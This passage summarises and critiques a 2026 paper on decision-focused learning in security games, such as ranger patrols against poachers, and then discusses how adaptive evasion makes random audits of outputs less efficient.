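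In *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026) study a defender who knows how opponents behave but not the facts they act on. For example, a park ranger predicts where elephants are and plans patrols, while poachers see the real locations and respond. They prove that a more accurate prediction can lead to a worse outcome, and in two kinds of security game, training on the outcome did better despite higher prediction error. They say this mismatch has no counterpart when one decision-maker acts alone, which seems too strong, because the more accurate prediction also led to the worse decision in the earlier choice between two routes.

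They also found that in some games, an imperfect prediction is better than a perfect one. This can't happen to a ranger who correctly predicts the response and chooses the best possible patrol against it. It can happen only in games where the defender plans in some other way.

An operator who can't predict how people will adapt can measure it afterwards, because a random audit samples current traffic. But adaptation makes the audit less efficient. If all 400 of A's misses moved to low-scoring outputs, the plan with 300 audits near the threshold and 1,700 elsewhere would still give an unbiased estimate, but it would need about 280,000 audits for a 20% margin, more than uniform sampling would need.
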